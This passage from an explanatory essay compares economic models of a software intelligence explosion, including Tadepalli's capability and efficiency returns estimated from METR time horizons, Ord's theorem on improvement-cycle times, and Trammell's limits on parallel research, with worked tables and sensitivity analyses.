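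But the models' final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. AI systems are quickly getting better at matching an expert's result with less computing power, but they are improving more slowly at getting a better result from the whole budget. The tasks also have quick feedback and easily checked results, and each fits on a single chip. They cannot show whether an improvement an AI finds on them would still work in a frontier training run.

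Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software could raise effective compute for training by at least five orders of magnitude in less than a year without more hardware. The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter predicts that computing power will be a strong bottleneck, but still puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year at about 15 percent. That estimate falls within Davidson's range, so the two sides disagree more about the argument than about the probability.

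### What an experiment would have to vary

Ho and Whitfill think that more statistical analysis of existing data will achieve little, and propose experiments instead. A company could randomly give its researchers different computing budgets and compare how much each discovers. Another experiment would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Researchers could also measure how much software progress comes from better data, which previous studies could only infer from published models.

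The budget experiment would need very large differences between the groups. Under the formula with equal weights, halving a researcher's computing power reduces research effort to 71 percent of its normal level if ρ is 0, 70 percent if ρ is −0.2 and 69 percent if ρ is −0.4. No realistic trial could distinguish these results. Cutting computing power to a hundredth reduces effort to 10, 6 and 4 percent for the same three values of ρ, which might be measurable. A short trial could still exaggerate the bottleneck, because people who suddenly lose 99 percent of their computing power would need time to find new ways of working. The experiment also would not show whether smarter or faster researchers could manage with less computing power.

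Companies could improve the existing estimates more cheaply by publishing their budgets. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask AI companies to disclose how they divide research spending among people, data, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report such figures. With yearly figures, researchers could replace Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research always gets a third as much computing power as training, and check whether the number of frontier-sized experiments stayed constant.

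Ho and Whitfill's scaling experiment is a more direct way to address whether small experiments are good enough, which budgets would not show. But as they point out, testing whether an innovation works at frontier scale takes enough computing power for a frontier training run, and very few organisations have that much.

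## Tadepalli's separate conditions for capability and efficiency

The models from Forethought and from Whitfill and Wu both treat AI research labour as one quantity that grows as software improves. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, rejects that premise because a crowd of weak researchers may never match an outstanding one. Suppose a training run keeps failing in its third week and a laboratory's AI system can't work out why. A thousand copies of the system could do more of the work that one copy can already do, but a human would still have to diagnose the failure.

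Tadepalli replaces the single stock of software quality with two quantities. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the output on those tasks per unit of computing power.

Tadepalli draws the line between capability and efficiency differently from everyday usage. An AI that starts to write better code at the same cost counts as more efficient, because it could already write code. The model therefore still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a single task, which Tadepalli finds easier to accept than the same assumption about research as a whole. An AI that chose research directions better than any human would also count only as more efficient, so the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement.

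### Two limits on research effort

The model holds the numbers of chips and human researchers fixed. People do the tasks that AI can't do, and σ is below 1, so tasks that lag behind limit total research effort. The table shows research effort at σ = 0.5 as a multiple of what the human researchers would achieve alone, and AI labour as a multiple of the human workforce.

| AI labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% | 99.99% |
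|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 55 | 101 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 99 | 5,050 | 10,001 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.0 | 100 | 9,903 | about 990,000 |

AI labour becomes more plentiful down each column, but the tasks that only people can do soon stop the extra labour from helping. AI can do more tasks further along each row, but the same chips have to cover them all, so research effort can't exceed the total supply of labour. Research effort is high only towards the bottom right, where AI can do nearly everything and AI labour is plentiful.

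Both limits rise with the level of technology, A. Tadepalli assumes that a 1 percent increase in A raises efficiency, and with it the supply of AI labour, by η (eta) percent, and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ (mu) percent. The supply of AI labour then grows in proportion to A^η. The limit from human tasks equals the human-only share raised to the power −1/(1 − σ), so it grows in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)).

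In the long run, research effort follows the slower of the two. If m is the smaller of η and μ/(1 − σ), Jones's law of motion makes the growth rate of A proportional to

A^(λm − β)

Growth accelerates if λm is larger than β. Because m is the smaller exponent, both exponents have to pass the test:

r_E = λη/β > 1

r_C = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

r_E is the return to research effort in efficiency, and r_C is the return in capability. If r_E is 0.8, AI labour grows too slowly to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, and progress fades whether r_C is 1.1 or 10. With a high r_C, AI can soon do almost any task, but there are too few AI researchers to do all the work. If instead r_C is 0.8, the tasks that still need humans limit progress, however fast AI labour grows.

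The human-only share never reaches zero in this model, so AI research is never fully automated. Progress can still reach a finite-time singularity if that share shrinks fast enough, much as in Davidson and colleagues' answer to the problem of weak links.

### From time horizons to a rate of automation

Technology in the model has no natural units, so nobody can measure η or μ directly. But on a balanced growth path, A grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. Substituting this into the two returns leaves only growth rates and σ:

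r_E = growth of efficiency / growth of research effort

r_C = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / [(1 − σ) × growth of research effort]

The formula for r_E uses the same single division as the earlier estimates of r, but applies it to the cost of running AI. The numerator of r_C is harder to find, because no one has published a full list of AI research tasks that records which ones AI can do.

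Tadepalli infers the automated share of research from METR's time horizons. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert and fits a curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of success from that time. The horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 percent. Tadepalli assumes that an AI system can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, so the automated share is the share of all working hours spent on tasks shorter than the horizon.

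The remaining assumption is that working hours follow a Pareto distribution for tasks above some length. In such a distribution, the share of hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k), so each doubling of T reduces that share by the same proportion. Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31 from the human completion times of METR's tasks. Each doubling of the horizon therefore automates

1 − 2^(−1.31) ≈ 60 percent

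of the work that only people could do before. If people had to do 10 percent of the work, one doubling would leave them with 4 percent and the next with 1.6 percent.

Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year. Tadepalli attributes about 46 percent of that growth to software and the rest to larger training runs, which would stop growing if the number of chips stayed fixed. Staff at leading AI companies, the measure of research effort, grew at 0.86 a year. With σ at 0.61 and efficiency growing at 0.92 a year,

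r_C = 1.31 × 0.458 × 1.93 / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

r_E = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 required for the next doubling. The limit set by human tasks rises about 11-fold.

Both conditions hold, but an r_E of 1.07 would produce a very gradual explosion. In the long run, each doubling of cumulative research would speed up progress by about 5 percent, so it would take about 47 doublings to make progress ten times as fast. The larger r_C would not reduce that number.

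Because only the smaller return matters, Tadepalli suggests that a government trying to prevent an explosion should slow efficiency rather than capability. At the central estimate, a 6 percent cut in r_E would be enough. But Tadepalli's 95 percent interval for r_E extends to 2.52, and at that value the cut would have to be 60 percent.

### The simulation and its 49 percent

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges that span published estimates and checked both conditions each time.

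| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so there is an explosion | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The 95 percent intervals are 0.45 to 2.52 for r_E and 0.60 to 8.22 for r_C, so either condition could fail. The efficiency return, r_E, is lower than r_C in 80 percent of draws. The median r_C is 2.01, well below the central estimate, because the ranges for k and σ extend further below their central values than above them.

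The 49 percent is the share of draws from chosen distributions that lead to an explosion, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of one. The growth rate of efficiency, for instance, is a weighted average of four estimates, one of which gets half the weight. If all four had equal weight, the share of draws with r_E above 1 would drop from 56 to about 42 percent, and the share with an explosion would drop below 40 percent. The result also depends on the model being right and on data from years of growing computing power still applying when that growth stops.

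A variance-based sensitivity analysis measures how much of the uncertainty in the outcome would disappear, on average, if researchers learned one input exactly. It fixes that input at each of its possible values in turn, lets the others vary, and averages the uncertainty that remains. Efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty and growth in research effort for 11 percent. The tail index k and σ account for 2 percent each, the software share for 1 percent, and growth in time horizons for almost nothing.

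No draws explode in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. Learning all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent of the uncertainty. The remaining 31 percent comes from combinations of inputs, since whether a moderate rate of efficiency progress is enough for an explosion depends on how fast research effort grew.

METR's horizons rank so low because r_C is above 1 in most draws anyway. The ranking covers only inputs that vary in the simulation. Computing power for experiments isn't in the model, so it isn't ranked, but it might well matter more than any input that is.

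### The four estimates of efficiency

The sources disagree most about the most important input. The last column shows the value of r_E calculated from each estimate alone.

| What the estimate measures | Growth a year | Weight | r_E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power to run open models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computing power to train language models to a fixed performance | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
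| Computing power to reach a fixed accuracy in image classification | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Gains in training efficiency that do not depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The top row measures the right quantity, because the model depends on how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run. But it relies on a small set of open models from between April 2024 and November 2025. The other estimates concern training and go back to 2012, while the growth in research effort comes mostly from the period since late 2022. Tadepalli therefore partly divides progress over one period by growth in research effort over another.

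With equal weights, r_E would be 0.92 instead of 1.07, so whether the efficiency condition holds depends on how much more one trusts the top row than the bottom one.

The bottom row comes from researchers who retrained old designs with and without individual innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a 2.6-fold gain did not depend on larger training runs. Epoch AI likewise suggests that much of the measured progress may come from scaling up a handful of such innovations, and that better data may matter more than new algorithms. In a software intelligence explosion, training runs could not keep growing by using more chips, so the row's low estimate may be more relevant than its weight of one sixth implies. Tadepalli removes the effect of larger training runs from r_C, but this is the only estimate of r_E that excludes gains that depend on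 scale.

The simulation almost never draws a rate as low as 0.09, because it spreads its draws around the average of the four sources. If it instead picked one source at random for each draw, with the same weights, the share of draws with r_E above 1 would barely change, at about 57 percent. The disagreement between the sources therefore affects this share less than the choice of weights does.

The growth in research effort is hardly more certain. If research effort includes computing power for experiments, its growth is 1.15 a year and r_E falls to 0.80. Measuring it by research and engineering staff across the whole sector, which grew by only about 23 percent a year, would raise r_E to 4.4.

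### How well time horizons measure automation

In METR's data, k more than doubles as the starting length for the fit rises from one hour to four, whereas it would stay about the same if task lengths followed a Pareto distribution. The table gives the r_C that results from each fit at Tadepalli's σ and at σ = 0.3, the value that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy.

| Tasks in the fit | Number | k | Remaining work automated per doubling | r_C at σ = 0.61 | r_C at σ = 0.3 |
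|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR tasks above 1 hour | 27 | 0.52 | 30% | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| METR tasks above 2 hours | 19 | 0.73 | 40% | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| METR tasks above 4 hours | 15 | 1.31 | 60% | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Open-source software issues above 4 hours | 21 | 1.87 | 73% | 4.9 | 2.7 |

One explanation is that long tasks are rarer than a Pareto distribution implies. Automation would then speed up as horizons lengthened, which would make an explosion more likely. Alternatively, the data may lack the longest tasks. METR (2026) reports that people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks expected to take eight hours or more. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates, which Tadepalli leaves out. The longest time in the fit is 18.5 hours. Research projects can last for months, and if such projects take up many of a laboratory's working hours, the true k is lower than 1.31.

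The growth rate of the horizon is better established. METR's larger set of tasks changed the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, but r_C would still be 2.7 with the older figure. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and uncertain completion times. It found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time, which is all that r_C depends on here, changed by less than 10 percent.

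Fithian (2026) notes in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. METR's trend since 2023 starts with GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes, so some of the rapid growth may have come from moving through a range where difficulty barely rises. But growth didn't slow once models passed that range. METR gives a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, the best of which reached a horizon of 320 minutes.

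Real research is a harder test of Tadepalli's threshold, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes data on tasks that researchers delegate to AI agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents in October completed 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. The success rate evidently declines slowly as tasks get longer, whereas Tadepalli assumes that it drops from 100 percent to zero at the threshold.

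The difference affects the rate of automation. The odds of success fall by about 37 percent between the two groups of tasks. If they fell that much with each doubling of task length, doubling the horizon would remove only about 37 percent of the failures on shorter tasks. Those failures would eventually make up most of the work left for people, and r_C would be about 1.7 instead of 3.45. Two groups of tasks are weak evidence for this pattern, especially since researchers choose which tasks to delegate.

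Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark horizons with data from inside AI companies. At 80 percent success, benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If these ratios stayed constant, r_C would not change. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. With Tadepalli's central values for the other parameters, r_C stays above 1 as long as the horizon for real research doubles every 15 months or faster.

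Anthropic has counted automated work directly, and Chan and colleagues report that AI systems did 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. The rest of the work therefore fell from 99 to 74 percent, a drop of a quarter, while Tadepalli's central values imply a drop of 65 percent over five months. Using Anthropic's rate in the formula gives an r_C of about 0.95, so the condition that looked safely met narrowly fails.

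That figure may well be too low. Anthropic's index covers the work AI led, while r_C concerns the work AI could do, and companies take time to hand over tasks. Automation that has just gone from 1 to 26 percent is probably speeding up, so the five-month average understates the current rate. A weakness of the index is that it partly relies on ratings by Anthropic's model Claude. Even so, the comparison suggests that the capability condition is less secure than a central value of 3.45 implies.

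### Computing power outside the model

Tadepalli's model uses all its computing power to run AI researchers, leaving none for training runs or experiments. Tadepalli calls the paper a theory of AI labour's contribution to an explosion rather than a complete account of computing power.

Ho and Whitfill's correction for fixed chips shows roughly how much the omission could matter. Suppose research effort is a Cobb-Douglas function with a weight of one third on labour, AI adds only to labour, and all research inputs together grew at 1.15 a year. Then r_E is 0.27 and r_C is 0.86, so both conditions fail. This is a severe version of the correction, because it ignores the possibility that better software may also reduce the compute that experiments need.

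Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees recent progress at Anthropic as evidence against the most severe bottlenecks. Computing power hasn't grown any faster, yet extra AI labour has already about doubled the pace of progress. If labour has a weight of one third and no work is duplicated, that doubling would take eight times the labour, so a milder bottleneck could still be present. Davidson also thinks a shortage may appear later, and that progress could slow if it depends on algorithms that only work at ever larger scales. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this evidence.

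The difficulty of coordinating millions of AI researchers could add a third condition, since Tadepalli's model represents losses from working in parallel only with a constant λ. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives Anthropic's teams of AI agents as an example of technology that makes coordination easier. If such technology improved more slowly than AI labour grew, it would set a third limit on research effort, and an explosion would require three returns above 1. With the other inputs unchanged, adding a condition could only lower the share of draws that explode.

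## Ord's model of how long each improvement cycle takes

A company that finds a better way to train AI systems doesn't benefit until it has trained a system that way. The equations behind r > 1, the innovation-network sum and Tadepalli's two conditions leave out this delay, so in them any rise in A speeds up research immediately. Ord finds that when each round of improvement takes time, growth can still accelerate, but a singularity is much harder to reach.

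### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

With dA/dt = k × A^p, all growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. An exponent of 1.001 is enough. Ord shows that this follows from the decision to use a power of A, which economists find convenient, and replaces the power with an arbitrary function:

dA/dt = f(A)

Since A rises by f(A) a year, a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) years. The whole climb from a starting level A₀ to infinity therefore takes

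t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this integral is finite and f(A) is positive for every A from the starting value up, A becomes infinite at time t*. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the integral is 1, so the singularity comes after one year. If f(A) = A, which gives exponential growth, the integral is infinite, so there is no singularity.

Ord's counterexample is f(A) = A log A. The growth rate of A is then log A, which keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral is still infinite, so A is finite at every date. Suppose A starts at 1 and its growth rate is 10 percent a year times (1 + log A), using natural logarithms. A is 5.6 after 10 years, when the hyperbolic path with the same initial growth rate becomes infinite. It reaches about 600 after 20 years and 190 million after 30, when a plain exponential would have reached 20.

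The difference is easier to see in the time that each doubling takes.

| dA/dt is proportional to | Time for the nth doubling | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| A | always the same | no |
| A log A | shrinks roughly as 1/n | no |
| A (log A)² | shrinks roughly as 1/n² | yes |
| A^1.1 | 7 percent shorter than the last | yes |
| A² | half as long as the last | yes |

The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows beyond any limit, while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. So an endless series of doublings can take infinite time even if each doubling is shorter than the last.

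A log A growth would occur if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, perhaps because they learned a little from one another. Ord finds this plausible but notes that duplicated work, or ideas getting harder to find, could easily push growth out of such a narrow range. If continuous equations fully described the process, he would consider this case little more than an interesting footnote.

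The integral test depends on f(A) all the way to infinity, so no measurement over a limited range can settle it. If AI capability grew by 10 percent in one month, and the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, A would never become infinite. Yet many people who saw growth of 10, 20 and 30 percent in the first three months would conclude that it was hyperbolic. Forethought's condition r > 1 implies a singularity only because Jones's law of motion fixes the shape of f(A) in advance.

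### Ord's theorem

Ord then drops the continuous equation and lets A rise in steps, one for each trip around the feedback loop:

next A = A + f(A)

If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the first five cycles raise it to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If every cycle takes a year, A doubles nearly 11 times in the fifth year, or about once every five weeks. But A is still finite after any number of years, whereas in the continuous equation with the same f(A) it reaches infinity after one year. With year-long cycles, A stays finite for any choice of f(A), because only finitely many cycles fit into a finite time and each adds a finite amount.

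A singularity therefore requires the cycles themselves to get shorter. Ord calls the length of a cycle its generation time, a term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. The late neutrons in the Chicago pile slowed it down by lengthening the average generation. If Tₙ is the generation time of the nth cycle and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings, Ord's theorem is that A reaches a singularity exactly when

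T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without bound.

Ord calls the first the Zeno condition, after the philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps in a finite time. The proof has three cases. If the cycle times add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles finish before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If the improvements add up to a finite total, A never exceeds that total, even after infinitely many cycles. If both conditions hold, A passes every finite level within the finite time that the cycles take.

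A large surplus on one condition can't make up for a small shortfall on the other. Ord compares two loops, to which the numbers here add a first cycle of one year:

- In one loop, the nth cycle takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A has about 620 digits after four cycles, a little over two years in. The cycle times add up to infinity, so there is no singularity.
- In the other, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. After 100 years A has gained about 516. It becomes infinite seven months later.

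After a million cycles the two loops have taken 14.4 and 13.5 years, so their cycle times would be hard to tell apart. The loop without the singularity is the more worrying one for anyone concerned about a sudden leap in AI capability.

The usual measure of speed, the doubling time, can't replace the generation time in this theorem. In the example with yearly cycles and f(A) = A², the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at one year. Continuous equations have no separate term for the length of a cycle, so they can't distinguish frequent small improvements from rare large ones.

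### A minimum cycle time

If no cycle can take less than a day, at most about 3,650 cycles fit into ten years, and A is still finite after the last one. Any minimum cycle time, however short, rules out a singularity, just as a fixed delay does in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*.

Ord considers it very unlikely that real cycles can get arbitrarily short. Some loops take decades, such as developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. Improving the main training process takes months. It can take an AI agent only seconds to redesign its own scaffold, the software through which a model uses tools and carries out tasks. But Ord expects these gains to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same.

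Ord illustrates cycle time with a toy model he credits to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. In the model, AI researchers run on computers and do all the work of making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes 2 years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1 year, the one after that 6 months, and so on. The times 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to 4 years. Speed also doubles without end, so both of Ord's conditions hold and the singularity comes at year 4.

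Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings still take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, so at year 3.75 computers are 16 times as fast as at the start. From then on, speed doubles every three months, which is exponential growth by a factor of 16 each year. At year 4, when speed becomes infinite in the original model, computers are 32 times as fast.

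| Shortest possible doubling | Eventual growth per year | Time until a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| no minimum | becomes infinite at year 4 | just under 4 years |
| 1 week | about 4.5 quadrillionfold | 4.2 years |
| 1 month | about 4,000-fold | 5.1 years |
| 3 months | 16-fold | 7.75 years |
| 6 months | 4-fold | 12 years |
| 1 year | 2-fold | 21 years |

For anyone trying to prepare, the length of the minimum cycle time matters far more than whether there is one. None of the rows below the first has a singularity, but a one-week minimum delays the millionfold gain by less than three months, while a one-year minimum delays it by 17 years.

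Growth settles into an exponential here because each cycle doubles speed. If each cycle added a fixed amount instead, growth would become linear. If each cycle brought a larger percentage gain than the last, growth would stay faster than exponential even with three-month cycles, and Ord now considers this kind of growth the default form of an explosion. He also sketches a path much like the three-month case. Progress starts as an exponential at human speed and accelerates while AI shortens the cycles, then settles into a much faster exponential at machine speed and levels off as AI approaches some limit.

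Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) uses a pair of continuous equations instead of a series of halvings. The price of computing halves every four years when only the human computer science community works on it. Money buys AI systems that enlarge the community, and prices fall faster in proportion to its size. The community eventually becomes infinitely large, and the level of spending changes only the date. If a year's spending could buy, at starting prices, as much AI as the whole human community, this takes 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51. Solomonoff warned that such infinities usually mean the equations have broken down, but he still thought the scientific community would very likely become a hundred times larger within the 11 years.

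Moravec, a roboticist who developed the idea further, found that a singularity doesn't require computers to keep doubling in speed. In Ord's account, one occurs if the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast. These speeds give generation times proportional to 1/n² and 1/n, the same two cases as in the table of doublings.

### The months spent on training

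For AI software, the most obvious minimum cycle time is the time needed to train a new system. Tom Davidson studied this constraint in the rough Forethought research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). His theoretical analysis implies that software progress would still accelerate, but the acceleration would take about 20 percent longer. A spreadsheet model in the same note gives much larger delays. If the first training run lasts 100 days, retraining makes the intelligence explosion take about three times as long, and at least ten months unless the inputs are very extreme. If the first run lasts 30 days, the explosion takes about twice as long and at least seven months.

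The two results differ because the theoretical analysis assumes that training runs gradually get shorter as the explosion approaches, so they are already very short by the spreadsheet's start date. The delay caused by training therefore depends on how much the runs have shortened beforehand. Forethought adds that running systems more efficiently, or improving them after training, might allow a very fast takeoff without retraining from scratch.

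Davidson counts an explosion as complete when capability in the model approaches infinity. By Ord's theorem, this can only happen if training times shrink towards zero. Davidson and Ord therefore agree about the mathematics, and a minimum training time would turn Davidson's explosion into one of the finite paths above. A minimum of two months would have a noticeable effect, though the effect of a few days might be barely noticeable.

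### How many researchers can work at once

Generation time limits how often AI can improve. The amount of research that fits into each cycle may also be limited, and Jones's law of motion leaves this limit out. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Engineers with an accurate simulator of the production line could test many changes at once, so better tools raise the limit.

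Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology and adds them to the model as a separate input:

effective research effort = the smaller of (research effort, what parallelization technology can absorb)

AI research faces the limit for two reasons. Experiments contain calculations that have to wait for earlier ones, and extra chips can run more experiments side by side but cannot shorten this sequence. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating plans, learn from one another's results and combine their work.

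Trammell distinguishes three cases. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual criterion holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still occurs but is slower. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

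A simple version in the notation of Jones's law shows what this does to r. Suppose that the limit on useful research effort grows in proportion to A^q, where q is below 1, and that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Once the limit applies, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λq − β), and it rises only if

q × r > 1

With r at 1.2, q has to be above 0.83, which means that each time software becomes twice as efficient, the number of AI researchers who can usefully work at once has to rise by at least 78 percent. With r at 2, an increase of 41 percent is enough.

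If, as Trammell believes, a lack of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past, historical growth rates can be used to estimate r but not q, because the other limit did not affect them. An r below 1 still rules out an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to establish one. This weakens every estimate in the Forethought table that supported an explosion.

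Trammell doesn't estimate how long the delay would be, because hardly anyone has studied how fast parallelization technology improves. The table uses the simple version to give a rough idea of how much the limit could matter. It takes pairs of λ and β from the section on Forethought's model, sets the first doubling at 4.5 months, and assumes that the limit applies from the start.

| λ | β | r | Time until progress is ten times as fast, q = 1 | q = 0.9 | q = 0.8 |
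|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 17 months | 26 months | 4.6 years |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 1.39 | 3 years | 4.6 years | 10 years |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 5 years | 12 years | never |

A q of 0.9 delays the tenfold pace by nine months in the top row and by about seven years in the bottom row. A small shortfall in coordination causes a longer delay the closer r is to 1.

AI researchers would probably be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and experiment logs without years of education. Trammell expects that switching from human to machine researchers could bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together. This would postpone the limit but not remove it if the number of researchers kept growing faster. But today's copies also share blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer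 to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

The limit also applies only to the gain from adding researchers. AI systems could become better at choosing what to investigate, and Trammell expects that further training could eventually make a team of them more varied in its thinking than a human team. An explosion driven by better judgement would depend less on q.

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient. Researchers could see at what point additional agents mostly duplicate work, and how far better coordination tools move that point. Fixing the time separates the limits of parallel work from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Unlike the experiments that Ho and Whitfill want, this one doesn't require a frontier training run.

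### How long the simple model fits

Defenders of hyperbolic models can answer much of this criticism well. They never expected A to become infinite, and an equation can be useful long before it fails. As Ord himself points out, a hyperbola may fit for only a short time, but if A rises by many orders of magnitude in that time, the model has predicted most of what matters and explained why A rose so fast.

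The strength of the reply depends on what ends the acceleration. A ceiling on software leaves plenty of room for acceleration if efficiency can still rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, as Forethought assumes. A minimum cycle time may leave much less. In Solomonoff's example, the three-month minimum takes effect after only a 16-fold gain. For the hyperbola to fit over a millionfold gain, doubling times would have to shrink to about two minutes.

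The hyperbola can describe slower explosions over a wider range of growth. In Jones's law with full automation, A grows by a factor of 10^(1/(λ − β)) before its doubling time falls to a tenth of its starting value. That factor is 10 in Solomonoff's example, where λ − β is effectively 1. It is about 370 with the values that Chan and colleagues use, and ten billion with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5. If each cycle brings one doubling and cycles can become at most ten times shorter, the hyperbola describes the slowest of these explosions over ten orders of magnitude and the fastest over one. The reply is therefore weakest for the sudden explosions that people find most alarming.

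Even there, the date of the singularity may be informative. If each cycle takes at least a week, Solomonoff's computers become a million times as fast only 0.2 years after the date when the simple model predicts infinite speed. If each cycle takes at least a year, they reach that point 17 years after the predicted date. Davidson and colleagues simulate a singularity in six years, and the usefulness of that date likewise depends on the delays their model leaves out.

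A takeoff can also be dangerous without a singularity, or even acceleration. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade. Safety researchers and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance. The criterion for accelerating growth would correctly classify this world as not accelerating.

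According to Ord, returns above 1 over some range of A are limited evidence for an explosion, and near the threshold small measurement errors can reverse the forecast. The choice of scale can also make growth look faster or slower than exponential. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly in Elo, the standard rating of playing strength. Because Elo is logarithmic, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have improved exponentially. Using a logarithmic scale doesn't change whether there is a singularity, because if a quantity grows without bound, so does its logarithm.

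Some measures can become infinite without anything dramatic happening. If an AI's failure rate falls from one task in ten to one in a thousand and then to zero, its reliability rises only from 90 to 100 percent, but the average time between its failures becomes infinite. Ord thinks METR's time horizons are somewhat like this. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark, but the system might still lack creativity or learn slowly. Tadepalli's capability return, however, treats every lengthening of the horizon as automating more of AI research as a whole.

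Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and the later stage in which models practise on tasks with checkable answers. He would also want to know how quickly and how far those times could fall. A company can look up how long its last training run took, but it would have to estimate r.

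## Cunningham and co-authors' direct measurement of the feedback loop

An AI company could avoid much of this modelling by measuring directly how much a small improvement in its current models improves the next ones. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues work out which numbers it would need. Several of the nine researchers also built models described earlier: Halperin the innovation network, Trammell the limit on parallel research, and Whitfill and Wu the two versions with conflicting results about computing power. In this paper they use a local reduction, which covers only small changes under present conditions. From data published up to the summer of 2026, they estimate that AI's help with AI research was too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself, though it was getting stronger.

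### Multiplying along a loop and adding the loops

Cunningham and colleagues draw each model as a diagram in which every arrow from one quantity to another has an elasticity. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the strengths of separate loops add up. Their baseline model has two loops. One runs directly from software efficiency, A, to the speed of further improvement, dA/dt, and has an elasticity of 1 − β in Jones's law of motion. The other, the core loop, runs from A to the capability of AI models, C, and then to dA/dt.

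Suppose β is 0.9, so the direct loop contributes 0.1. If 1 percent more efficient software makes models 2 percent more capable, and 1 percent more capable models speed up improvement by 0.4 percent, the core loop contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The two loops sum to 0.9, so when A is 1 percent higher, improvements arrive only 0.9 percent faster. The growth rate of A therefore falls unless the company adds researchers or chips. If 1 percent more capable models sped up improvement by 0.5 percent instead, the sum would be 1.1 and the growth rate would rise.

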